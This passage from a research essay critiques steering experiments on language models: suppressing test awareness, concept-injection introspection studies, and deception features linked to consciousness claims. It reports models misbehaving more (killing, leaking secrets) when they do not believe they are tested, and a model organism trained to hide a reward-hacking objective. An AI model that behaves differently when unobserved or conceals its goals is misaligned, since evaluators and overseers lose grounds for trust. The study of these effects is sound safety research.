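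It is less clear which belief the vector changed, because the prompts varied both the grader (a script or a human) and the criterion (correctness or overall quality). A reader who replied to the post separated these two factors with a two-by-two design, then steered with the part of each vector that did not overlap with the other. The table shows the results at strengths of −0.1 and +0.1, where positive values steer toward a script or a stricter focus on correctness. The last column gives the gap between an answer's score under the stated grading rule and its general quality.

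| Vector | Killing, % | Leaking secrets, % | Score minus quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 to 88 | 72 to 88 | 13 to 23 |
| Grader only | 72 to 72 | 72 to 72 | 12 to 23 |
| Criterion only | 56 to 78 | 50 to 92 | 18 to 15 |
| Random | 66 to 72 | 78 to 62 | 18 to 17 |

Killing increased with the focus on correctness, while the tendency to pursue a high score depended on the grader. The explanation that a model turns ruthless when a machine grades it therefore doesn't fit both results. The random vector changed leaking by 16 percentage points, as much as the original vector did but in the opposite direction, and by 46 points at three times the strength. One random vector is too few to show how often a disturbance would have such a large effect, so the leaking results are weak evidence for either belief.

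The vector was also almost perpendicular to one made by comparing prompts that mentioned grading with prompts that did not. The experiment is therefore evidence about how a model responds to different kinds of grading, not about whether it knows it is being tested. Preliminary experiments with prompts alone gave results in the same direction as steering, which makes it less likely that the effects are artefacts of adding a vector.

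### Changed belief, lost capability or a direct push

If a model misbehaves more when researchers suppress its test awareness, it may have stopped believing that it is being tested. Steering may instead have damaged its reasoning, so that it takes the obvious next action without considering the consequences. Or the vector may contain a direction that affects ethical behaviour regardless of what the model believes. Anthropic thinks this last explanation is unlikely for Sonnet 4.5, because neither the prompt pairs nor the examples that activate the features seem to concern good or bad conduct. But a vector can contain more than its label suggests. Suppressing "fake or suspicious content", for example, might make a model less suspicious of everything, including dishonest users.

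The three explanations predict different results in three further experiments:

| Explanation | Same vector when the model suspects no test | Control vectors matched for capability loss | Prompt that removes the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed belief | Little extra misbehaviour | Less misbehaviour than with the awareness vector | More misbehaviour |
| Lost capability | More misbehaviour | About as much as with the awareness vector | No increase expected |
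| Direct push | More misbehaviour | Less than with the awareness vector | No increase expected |

Suppose that a model answers 80 per cent of questions about long email threads correctly, and that suppressing awareness lowers this to 74 per cent. To control for this loss of capability, researchers would adjust the strength of each of several random or neutral-sentence vectors until it also lowered accuracy to 74 per cent. They would then run the scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. Lost capability could explain nearly the whole effect if the awareness vector produced misaligned actions in 9 per cent of scenarios and the controls averaged 8 per cent, but not if the controls averaged 1 per cent.

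Anthropic did not use controls of this kind for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, and neither did the studies of open models. Matching vectors by length or KL divergence doesn't equalise the harm to the model's abilities, so it can't replace these controls.

The ability that researchers match also has to be relevant. Anthropic found that suppressing Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested had no significant effect on its accuracy on two sets of biology questions. Anthropic was checking whether the model deliberately did worse when it suspected a test, but the result also suggests that steering left its knowledge of biology largely intact. It is weaker evidence that the model could still notice, among dozens of emails, that a file was evidence of wrongdoing. A closer measure would use the same scenarios without the temptation and ask the model which files it must not delete. The questions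 should also look like ordinary work. If a model tries harder, or less hard, when it suspects a test, removing the suspicion could change its score without damaging its abilities.

To check whether the steering vector also causes misbehaviour directly, researchers could use it to suppress the model's belief that it is being tested while stating in the prompt that the situation is a test. If that belief keeps the model well behaved, restoring it should reduce the misbehaviour. If the misbehaviour remained, the result would be ambiguous, because the vector might have overridden the prompt. In a model organism, the marker could show whether that had happened, at least for the kinds of test that the marker tracks.

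Researchers can check steering results separately by changing the belief without a vector. They can do this with prompts, but prompts have their own side effects. For example, telling a model that it is not being tested may lead it to reason about why it was told so. Researchers have also added or removed remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which this changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which it had at most a small effect on the answers of open models. These edits change the activations only through the text, so they avoid the damage that a strong vector can do, but they can't remove a belief that the model never wrote down.

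## Injecting a concept and asking the model whether it notices

Language models will describe their own thoughts if asked, but they learned from text in which people describe theirs, so a convincing description may not reflect anything the model is computing. Concept injection tests whether it does. Researchers add the steering vector for a concept such as bread, so that they know one thing about the model's internal state. They then ask the model whether it notices anything unusual and measure how it reports on the manipulation.

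### The experiment on Claude

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published online in October 2025, tested Anthropic's Claude models this way. To make each vector, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about one word, then subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Steering began just before the question and continued throughout the answer.

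Lindsey set four criteria for introspective awareness:

- The model's description of its state must be accurate.
- It must depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
- The influence must be internal. A model that works out its state by reading what it has already written does not qualify.
- The description must come from a metacognitive representation, meaning that the model represents the thought as a thought it is having.

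The last criterion is the hardest to test. If a researcher steers a model towards love and asks what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because the vector has made that word likely. Lindsey therefore first asked the model whether there was an injected thought, because a vector for bread has no obvious connection with the word "yes". The model's answer is still only indirect evidence, and Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments don't demonstrate metacognitive representations.

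Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. When a concept was injected about two thirds of the way through the layers, they claimed to detect a thought and then correctly named the concept on about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without injection, the production models never claimed to detect a thought. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often made this false claim, as did models trained only to predict text.

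Strengths of 2 and 4 worked about equally well. At higher strengths, the model mentioned the concept more often, but its answers eventually became incoherent. Injection at very late layers sometimes made the model mention the concept without reporting an injected thought, or report one only after writing the word, which fails the third criterion.

Random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at a strength of 8, and even then the model reported only 9 of 100 injections. As in the sycophancy experiments, vectors of equal length can have unequal effects. Reversed concept vectors at a strength of 4 were about as noticeable as the originals. The words Claude named in response to random and reversed vectors followed no discernible pattern, so it could apparently report an injection while making up its content.

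### How uncertainty can look like detection

Injection might make a model answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which Claude normally answered "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Sridharan, in *Introspection or entropy?*, argues that counting answers is too coarse, because injection can make "no" much less probable without changing the model's answer.

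Sridharan tested 14 open models from five families with 50 concepts, measuring the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". Injection raised this difference on the detection question, but also on factual questions such as whether the Earth is flat. Averaged over the models, it rose only 0.013 more on the detection question than on the factual questions (95 per cent confidence interval −0.138 to 0.163). The results varied widely between models, from 4.14 more in a small Qwen model to 2.83 less in a larger one.

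The model's initial confidence explained much of the variation. The more confident it was in "no", the further injection moved it towards "yes". On questions where the correct answer was "yes", such as whether the Earth is round, several models moved towards "no". Individual models varied, but overall, injection seemed to make confident answers less certain, whether they were "yes" or "no".

A worked example shows how this could pass for detection. If d is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", and these are the only possible answers, then

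P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

Suppose that injection reduces every d to a quarter of its original size, whatever the question:

| Question | d before | d after | "Yes" before | "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −4 | −1 | 1.8% | 27% |
| Is the Earth flat? | −16 | −4 | under 0.001% | 1.8% |
| Is the Earth round? | 16 | 4 | over 99.999% | 98% |

In 50 trials, the model would report an injected thought about 13 times and call the Earth flat about once. A researcher who counted answers might conclude that injection specifically affected the detection question, although it had the same effect on all three questions.

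Comparing raw logit shifts can cause the opposite error and hide a real detection. In the example, d rises by 3 for the detection question and by 12 for the flat-Earth question. If the model also detected the injection, and this raised d for the detection question by another 2, the total shift of 5 would still be much smaller than 12. Sridharan's plots of the shift against the starting point partly address this. A more direct control would be an unrelated question that also starts at −4. Loss of confidence alone would raise its rate of "yes" to 27 per cent, so a higher rate on the detection question would need another explanation. Loss of confidence alone also can't raise a rate from below 50 per cent to above it.

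In small models, the objection seems to be correct. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general shift towards "yes" accounted for the whole increase on the detection question.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found little sign of such a shift when they asked two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, simple factual questions. The models did worse on questions that resembled the original prompt. At many layers, Qwen claimed that another model had received an injection as often as it claimed to have received one itself. Even at layer 30, one of the best, at one injection strength, Qwen said that it felt as though it had hands in 29 per cent of its coherent answers and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16 per cent. But its average detection rate at that layer was 54 per cent, and it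 never claimed an injection in 30 trials without one. A bias towards "yes" therefore explains part of the effect in Qwen, but probably not all of it.

### Naming the concept

Even if a model has detected something, it may need no further insight to name the concept. Once the model has written that it detects a thought about something, an injected vector for bread makes "bread" a likely next word. Sridharan calls this concept leakage.

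Sridharan ran a mismatch test to find out whether the models' answers depended on the injected concept. He asked each model whether it detected a thought about, for instance, oceans, while injecting a vector for either oceans or something very different, such as masquerades. None of the 14 models moved significantly further towards "yes" when the concepts matched. This is evidence that the models did not identify the concept, but they may still have detected something, because a model that detected a disturbance without identifying its content would also answer "yes" equally often in both cases.

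*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) measures leakage in models that process images as well as text. It compares a prompt about injected thoughts with a prompt for only the first word that comes to mind. When asked about injected thoughts, Qwen3-VL-8B reported one in 61 per cent of trials with a concept injection, 9 per cent with a random injection and none without an injection. But it named the concept in only 3.3 per cent of trials, compared with 8.7 per cent under the first-word prompt. Among the models that followed the first-word prompt, only Gemma-3-27B named the concept more often when asked about injected thoughts. For the others, ordinary steering is enough to explain their correct answers.

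Researchers can also stop steering before they ask the model whether it notices anything. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an earlier part of the conversation, whose words they had fixed in advance. A transformer stores some of its results for earlier tokens so that attention can use them later, and any trace of the injection had to come from those stored results. In a reply to Sridharan, a member of this team argued that steering during the answer adds noise, which could account for much of the observed uncertainty.

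When the prompt gave only a plain description of the experiment, injection raised the probability of "yes" on the detection question from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a transformer could draw on its earlier states, injection raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. Injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but by as much as 25.8 points on questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under some prompts, the change on these harder questions was larger than on the detection question. We'd expect this if part of the effect depends on the model's initial confidence.

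The researchers then tested whether the model's answers revealed which of nine concepts they had injected. The prompt listed the concepts by number, in a different order each time, and the model had to reply with a number. Injecting a vector for death makes the model more likely to write "death", but the vector has no fixed connection with any particular number, so this effect alone could not produce the right answer.

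With the best of 24 prompts, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues recovered 1.66 bits of information about which of nine equally likely concepts had been injected. Perfect identification would provide log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. They identified programming almost every time, death in 89 per cent of cases and truth in 86 per cent, but never cats or bread. They took these answers from layer 62 of 64, converting its activation into word probabilities as if it were the last layer. The signal weakened before reaching the output.

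Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them as the result of an injection. The model could have picked "death" from the list because its stored activations were still related to death, without representing that anyone had put the idea there. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They also found the most information about the concept under a prompt where the model's yes-or-no answers were no better than chance.

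### Detecting a disturbance without its content

Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts and examined the models' wrong guesses. If a model had partial access to the content of an injected concept, its wrong guesses should be related to that concept, such as "ocean" for "river". Instead, 74.8 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. Both models tended to name concrete, pleasant things, whatever the injected concept was.

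When the researchers stopped steering Qwen before it began its answer, it detected the injection about as often, but it mentioned the concept much less often if the injection was at a middle or late layer. Correct names appeared later in its answers than wrong ones. At layer 35, for example, a wrong guess came after about 12 words and a correct one after about 43, perhaps because continued steering takes time to overcome the default guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened, but that their correct names for the concept come from steering.

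The detection rates exclude incoherent answers, and the researchers included settings in which as few as 5 per cent of answers were coherent, so the rates may overstate how common detection was. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* describes 400 injections into the same Llama model, none of which succeeded by Lindsey's standard. At low strengths the model wrote coherently but didn't mention the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept amid nonsense. The experiment used only two concepts and a compressed copy of the model, so it doesn't refute the larger study, but it shows how narrow the range of useful strengths can be.

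A smaller Llama model gave different results for different questions. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) used Lindsey's prompt with Llama 3.1 8B and matched Claude's success rate of 20 per cent at the best setting. When the model had to choose the injected concept from ten options, it was right at most 18 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It reached 56 per cent with two options and 60 per cent on a reworded question about whether a concept had been injected, where guessing would give 50 per cent in both cases. A model that could read the concept from its own activations should have found multiple choice easier than naming the concept unaided.

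The same model also had to classify the injection as weak, moderate, strong or very strong. Over all settings, it was right in 18.3 per cent of trials, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, partly because incoherent answers counted as wrong. Its accuracy reached 70 per cent in the best setting, but that setting used a single strength, 9, for which the right answer was always "moderate". A model that simply preferred "moderate" would also do well there. To show that it can judge strength, the model would have to give higher ratings as strength increased at a fixed layer.

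### A mechanism in Gemma

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, with Lindsey as an adviser, looked for the components responsible for detection. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and injected 500 concepts. At their main setting, the model reported about 39 per cent of injections and never reported one when there was none. False positives also stayed at zero when the prompt gave the model another way to mention the concept or told it that injections were rare. Two other prompts, one that described injections as strong associations and one that didn't mention injection, produced more false positives and fewer detections.

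Before its later training, the same model answered "yes" in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not a concept had been injected. In another open model, OLMo, the ability to distinguish trials with an injection from those without one appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, although none of that training was about injections. Researchers have also trained models directly to detect steering, but those models may have learned a new skill rather than used one they already had.

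Macar and colleagues traced detection in Gemma to two groups of features. Many features in the layers just after the injection become more active as its strength increases, and different features respond to different directions. Together they suppress a second group in later layers, called gates, which normally promote the answer "no". Resetting the gates during injected runs to their activity without injection reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying their activity from injected runs into runs without injection raised detection to as much as 25.1 per cent. The gates are therefore largely necessary and partly sufficient for detection. Naming the concept depended mostly on other components in later layers.

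Macar and colleagues subtracted one easily detected concept's vector from another's and injected the difference in both directions. In 23.3 per cent of pairs, both directions triggered detection. If detection depended only on vectors pointing towards "yes", reversing a vector that triggered it should have pushed the model towards "no". Changing the features that most directly promoted "yes" also had little effect.

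This is good evidence against a simple bias towards "yes", but less decisive against Sridharan's explanation. Many of the gates are active around negative answers to questions in general, so suppressing them could also weaken a "no" to a question about the shape of the Earth. However, Gemma reported a thought in 97 per cent of trials with the vector for trees, whereas losing confidence in "no" could raise the rate to only about 50 per cent.

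The detection rate also depends on how willing a model is to claim that it has thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed Gemma's refusal direction and injected at a lower strength, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A low detection rate may therefore mean that a model has a signal of the injection but doesn't report it.

### Which claims survive

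The best-supported claim about Claude is that Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes report an injection correctly and almost never report one that did not happen. It is less certain that they name the concept by introspection, because Lindsey kept steering while they answered. Only Anthropic can run the mismatch test on these models, as Sridharan and another researcher agreed in the comments on *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B*. Results from open models make leakage a plausible explanation for Claude naming concepts correctly, but can't establish it.

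Another of Lindsey's experiments is less open to this objection. Lindsey asked Claude for the word that came to mind after reading a sentence, but replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the vector for bread at the tokens before the word, Claude more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector at the later question didn't have a similar effect. A vector for bread has no obvious way to favour "I meant to say that" over "it was an accident", so this is evidence that Claude uses its earlier activations to judge whether it intended a word. The invented reasons show that the rest of its report can still be false.

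There is good evidence that some large open models detect an injected disturbance, but little evidence that they can identify it by introspection. It is also unclear whether they detect the injection itself or just that something is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials without steering in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these as injected thoughts. This wasn't clearly a mistake, because the only other answer was that nothing had happened. But the models still couldn't reliably distinguish prompting from steering when manipulation through the prompt was offered as a third answer.

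Asking where an injection happened avoids the bias towards "yes", but a correct answer may still require very little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector into one of nine numbered sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence they had altered. The fully trained base model was right 89.6 per cent of the time when they injected at the first layer, but only 37.7 per cent at the seventh. A linear probe on a later activation reached 99.1 per cent for first-layer injections. Early in training, the probe was already 98.3 per cent accurate while the model's answers were still at chance. Even with random, untrained weights, the probe reached 37.2 per cent, well above the 11.1 per cent expected by chance. An injection therefore leaves a trace that a linear probe can detect even in an untrained network, and a model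 could learn to report that trace without any wider access to its own computation.

### When the vector writes the answer

Leakage is a problem for any study that steers a model and then asks it about itself. Suppose a researcher adds a vector for sadness and asks the model how it feels. Even if the model says "sad" more often as the strength increases, and the result passes the usual controls, the vector may only have made the matching words more likely, as with personality traits. Morris and Plunkett, as summarised by Macar and colleagues, call this causal bypassing, meaning that the intervention produces an accurate report by a route that doesn't pass through the state the report describes. Woodward's conditions rule out such a route for the same reason they rule out the inert pill.

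A better comparison is to give the steered model a prompt that doesn't ask about its state, such as a request for any adjective. If it says "sad" just as often, asking about its feelings made no difference. Researchers who ask a yes-or-no question about whether a model has some experience also need unrelated questions, including some about other systems, that the model is equally likely to answer "yes" to before steering. They should also reverse the question, so that the model sometimes has to answer "no" to report the state.

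Stopping the steering before the question and numbering the options in random order remove the direct link between the vector and the words of the answer, but not the lingering effects of steering. A person who has just read a story about a funeral may pick "death" from a list of words without realising why, and a model's stored activations could influence its choice in the same way.

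## Suppressing deception features and asking about experience

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) suppressed sparse autoencoder features labelled as deception and role-play, then asked Llama 3.3 70B whether it was conscious. The answer was yes 96 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent when they amplified the features. What the steering changed is disputed, because these features are less obviously connected to the answer than a vector for bread is to the word "bread". Berg and colleagues don't claim that the result shows current models to be conscious, and the experiment can't settle that question either way.

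### A prompt about focusing on focus

Most models disclaim consciousness when asked directly, so Berg and colleagues wrote a prompt that never mentions it. The prompt describes a "self-referential feedback loop" and tells the model to focus on focus itself, stay with the present state and avoid abstract, third-person explanation. After the model replied, they asked what, if anything, "the direct subjective experience" was then. A judge model classified whether the answer reported an experience.

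They tried this on seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported an experience in 66 per cent of trials and the others in at least 96 per cent. In the three control conditions, six of the models almost never reported an experience. Claude 4 Opus did so in 82 per cent of trials when it first wrote about Roman history, 22 per cent when it first generated ideas about consciousness, and 100 per cent when it went straight to the question.

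Unlike the control prompts, the self-referential prompt also discourages third-person explanation. A disclaimer beginning "As an AI language model" is close to a third-person explanation, so the prompt may work partly by discouraging the usual denial of experience.

### Six features, thirteen strengths

Berg and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B using features that the company Goodfire had made available. They chose six whose labels concerned deception or role-play, and added a multiple of each feature's direction while the model wrote. Strengths ran from −0.6 to +0.6, the range in which these features were reportedly most stable. After the model replied to the self-referential prompt, they asked it, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?", and told it to answer as honestly, directly and authentically as possible.

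Berg and colleagues have published the percentage of affirmative answers at each strength, based on ten answers per setting:

| Feature label | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters pretending or feigning behavior | 90 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Maintaining deception or cover stories | 90 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Assistant actively roleplaying a character | 100 | 90 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
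| Tactical deception and misdirection | 70 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 60 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Maintaining roleplay by concealing artificial nature | 100 | 90 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The feature labelled "acts of deception and dishonesty", the label closest to plain lying, had the smallest effect (−0.6), though ten answers are too few to rank the features reliably. The unsteered figure, three out of ten, is the same in every row and apparently comes from a single set of ten answers. It is compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 60 per cent, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from suppression and how much from amplification.

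The main figures, 96 and 16 per cent, come from steering two to four of the features together, with 50 trials in each direction at strengths between 0.4 and 0.6. Chance can't explain a difference that large in samples of that size.

### The control tasks

Berg and colleagues repeated the steering after each of the three control prompts, with 20 trials per condition. The model never reported an experience, whether they suppressed or amplified the features. They conclude that the effect is specific to self-referential processing.

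But steering could have multiplied the odds of an affirmative answer by the same factor in every condition without a visible effect in the controls. A rise from 30 to 96 per cent multiplies those odds by 56. If the unsteered model gave an affirmative answer after a control prompt once in 10,000 trials, the same increase would raise the rate to only about 0.6 per cent, and a researcher who ran 20 trials would see no such answers about nine times in ten. As with concept injection, a fairer control would use a prompt unrelated to self-reference after which the unsteered model already answers "yes" about 30 per cent of the time.

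Suppression might also have weakened everything the model had learned from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that discourages unwanted answers. To test this, Berg and colleagues steered the model on requests for violent, toxic, sexual, politically biased and self-harm content, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. Average scores stayed between 1.00 and 1.35 when the features were suppressed. Amplifying them raised the average for toxicity from 1.00 to 2.05 and for political bias from 1.35 to 1.90, and hardly changed the rest. This is good evidence that suppression did not remove the model's general restraints, but it doesn't rule out a narrower effect on disclaimers about consciousness, which the model may have learned separately.

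The third test comes closest to a manipulation check. On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, the model answered truthfully 44 per cent of the time with the features suppressed and 20 per cent with them amplified. Suppression did better in 28 of 29 categories. However, this compares two steered conditions, so it can't show whether suppression improved truthfulness or amplification reduced it. A false answer also isn't necessarily a lie, since the model may have failed to retrieve the right one.

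Berg and colleagues also did not compare their features with random ones. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable control, which is to steer many randomly chosen groups of the same number of features and see how often they have as large an effect.

### The argument against role-play

Berg and colleagues use these results to argue against the idea that the model claims experience because it is playing a part for the user. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

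1. If the claims were role-play, strengthening the model's tendency to deceive or play a part should produce more of them.
2. The six features control that tendency.
3. Amplifying the features produced fewer claims, and suppressing them produced more.
4. The claims are therefore not role-play of this kind, and models "may be roleplaying their denials of experience rather than their affirmations".

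The third premise is what Berg and colleagues observed. The first is doubtful even if the labels are right. They acknowledge that a model could describe experience by drawing on human writing about it, without representing this as a performance. We would then not expect deception features to be active. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) thinks this is what happens.

The features may also represent the topic of pretence rather than the act of pretending. Adding that topic to an answer about consciousness could make the model describe its own awareness as fake, which counts as a denial. Some answers under amplification fit this explanation, including one that calls the model's words "a fabrication of awareness" and another that describes a machine maintaining "the illusion of awareness". Suppressing the topic would make such denials less likely. The curves would then slope in the direction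 Berg and colleagues found, even if the model were not lying in either case.

### How far to trust a feature's label

The second premise depends heavily on the feature labels. Researchers commonly produce a label by having a language model read passages that activate a feature and describe what the passages have in common. The resulting label is a hypothesis about what text activates the feature, and this procedure doesn't test the effect of steering with the feature.

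Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined both questions in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* by trying to replicate Anthropic's earlier work on feature steering, using public autoencoders for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They reproduced the basic results. A feature labelled as mentions of coffee was active on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese. When they amplified it, the model named coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita. More abstract features, such as one for regret and mourning, also behaved as labelled.

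Other labels were misleading. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A researcher who tested this feature only on questions about drinks could have seen coffee disappear from the answers and concluded that the label was right. Two features in other layers had the same label but were active on different words and had different effects. Another feature, labelled as references to drinks, was active after "cup of" even when the next word was "poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone.

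Steering could also produce the wrong answer when the feature's label seemed reasonable. At a strength of 1, a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and it produced tennis only at 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at 5 but tea at 6. Amplifying a feature for pigeons changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at all three strengths tested.

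Ronge and colleagues' study shows that a feature can influence behaviour in the expected direction for a reason that has little to do with its label. But they selected these examples and used a smaller model with different autoencoders, so the study doesn't show how often labels are misleading, or that Berg and colleagues' labels are wrong.

Directions made from examples of deception can be unreliable too. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares directions made from instructed deception, where a model was told to deceive, with directions made from spontaneous deception, where it was not. On prompts that sometimes led the model to fabricate, its average deception score was 6.2 without steering. Subtracting one of the spontaneous directions lowered the score to 2.3 at a strength of −0.5 but raised it to 20.4 at −1, with answers still almost fully coherent. Subtracting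 an instructed direction at −1 lowered it to 1.3. Six random directions at that strength gave scores between 4.1 and 10.5. "Deception" may therefore cover several variables, and suppressing a direction with that name can make a model more deceptive.

### Trained disclaimers

In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) suggest that the features may track compliance with the later stages of training. Suppressing them would then give the model a different belief rather than reveal one it had been hiding.

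There is good evidence that models learn their disclaimers from a small, selected part of their training data. Šekrst counted how often the phrase "as an AI language model" appears in the training data for two families of open models. It never appeared in one of the two pretraining collections and appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens in the other. In the example conversations used later in training, it appeared about 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens.

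The habit of denying consciousness is easy to disrupt. A small OLMo model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. *As a Language Model* (2026) reports that the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking, switches this kind of self-description on and off, and that steering can do the same.

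*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that removing a model's safety mechanisms raised its average score for attributing a mind to itself from 2.17 to 4.77. The features in Berg and colleagues' experiment might overlap with these mechanisms, though their tests on harmful requests make a broad overlap unlikely.

If suppressing deception features removes a trained disclaimer, Berg and colleagues are partly right, because the model had learned to give that denial. But a learned denial is a lie only if the model represents the opposite as true, and the answer that replaces it may be no better informed. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that training suppresses some of what models say about themselves, but that removing the suppression doesn't restore self-knowledge. Šekrst argues that trained denials and trained affirmations are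 equally poor evidence about a model's states.

Suppression may also have helped the model continue in the style of the self-referential prompt. One affirmative answer, "Focus on the present state. Yes.", mostly repeats the instructions. A general shift towards "yes", as in some concept-injection experiments, could also have produced some of the reports of experience, because "yes" was always the answer that counted as one.

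### Testing whether the denials are lies

Kaiser and Enderby tried to test directly whether the denials were sincere. They trained probes on questions with known answers to tell whether the true answer was yes or no. Some of the training prompts told the model to say "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth, so that the probes would not just learn to predict its reply. They then asked roughly 50 questions about consciousness, in versions about humans, language models in general and the model itself.

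Qwen3-32B gave "yes" an average probability of 0.98 when asked about humans and 0.16 when asked about itself. The most accurate probe gave 0.98 and 0.09. When Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the model that Berg and colleagues steered, was asked about itself, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.23 and the probe gave 0.21. When Kaiser and Enderby ordered Qwen to answer "yes", it did, but the most accurate probe still gave a probability below 0.35. Two other kinds of probe were less accurate, and their results tended to match the forced answer.

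These results count against the idea that models ordinarily lie when they deny being conscious. They don't directly contradict Berg and colleagues, because Kaiser and Enderby didn't use the self-referential prompt, which may create a state the model otherwise lacks. The features could also play a different role after that prompt, as the drinks feature did after "cup of". Kaiser and Enderby propose applying their probes after the self-referential prompt. Adding feature steering to that experiment would show whether suppressing the features changes only the model's answer or also which statements the probe classifies as true.

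A forthcoming study of the same Llama model by Berg, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street is the closest thing to a reply from the original team. According to *The State of AI Consciousness Research*, a survey on which Berg gave feedback, the researchers let two copies of the model talk freely. Amplifying features related to sincerity led the copies to discuss their own consciousness, while amplifying features for sycophancy or agreeableness did not. This makes it less likely that the model talks about consciousness just to please. The labels are still a problem, since "sincerity" could also stand for an intimate style of writing. The survey acknowledges that suppressing deception may only bring out a habit of claiming consciousness that the model learned from human text.

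### Checking what the features control

In the experiment, steering these features strongly changed how Llama 3.3 70B answered one question after one kind of prompt. The size of the effect and the orderly curves are good evidence that the features influence the answer, but they don't show what the features represent. We would expect similar curves if the features represented deception, the topic of pretence or a trained disclaimer.

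To test whether the features represent the model's own deception or just the topic of deception, researchers can record them while the model tells ordinary lies and while it writes honestly about liars. If they represent the model's own deception, they should be active in the first case and much less active in the second. A false answer is a lie only if the model knows the truth, so researchers should first confirm that it answers the same questions correctly when it has no reason to lie.

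A model organism would allow a stronger test. *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession* studies a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide this objective. Forty-three features differed reliably between answers that concealed the objective and answers that confessed it, but some reflected language patterns that predated this training. Researchers could suppress Berg and colleagues' six features in this model and see whether it confesses more often. They should also suppress them in a copy without this training, to check that suppression doesn't produce false confessions.

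To test for trained disclaimers, researchers need to ask the model questions about itself that have nothing to do with experience. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) reports that a vector made from answers claiming and denying consciousness also made models more likely to attribute other properties to themselves. Nearly all the examples used to make the vector concerned mental attributes, so checks that asked only about mental traits would have missed this broader effect. The paper therefore draws no conclusion about mechanism from its steering results.

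Researchers could suppress the deception features and ask Llama whether it has hands or grew up in a village. If it also said yes to these questions, suppression would have made it adopt a human speaker's point of view rather than report more honestly. The precautions against a bias towards "yes" in concept-injection studies apply here too.

If the features passed these tests and had larger effects than random groups of features, there would be good reason to accept the second premise. The first premise would still be open to doubt, because the features could pass every test in a model that imitates human descriptions of experience without representing the imitation as a performance.

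## A readable representation that did not change choices

A steering experiment may also find no clear effect on behaviour. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied a distinction that affects how people gamble. They found a direction in a small language model that tracked the distinction, but steering along it did not reliably change how much the model bet.

### Paper losses and realised losses

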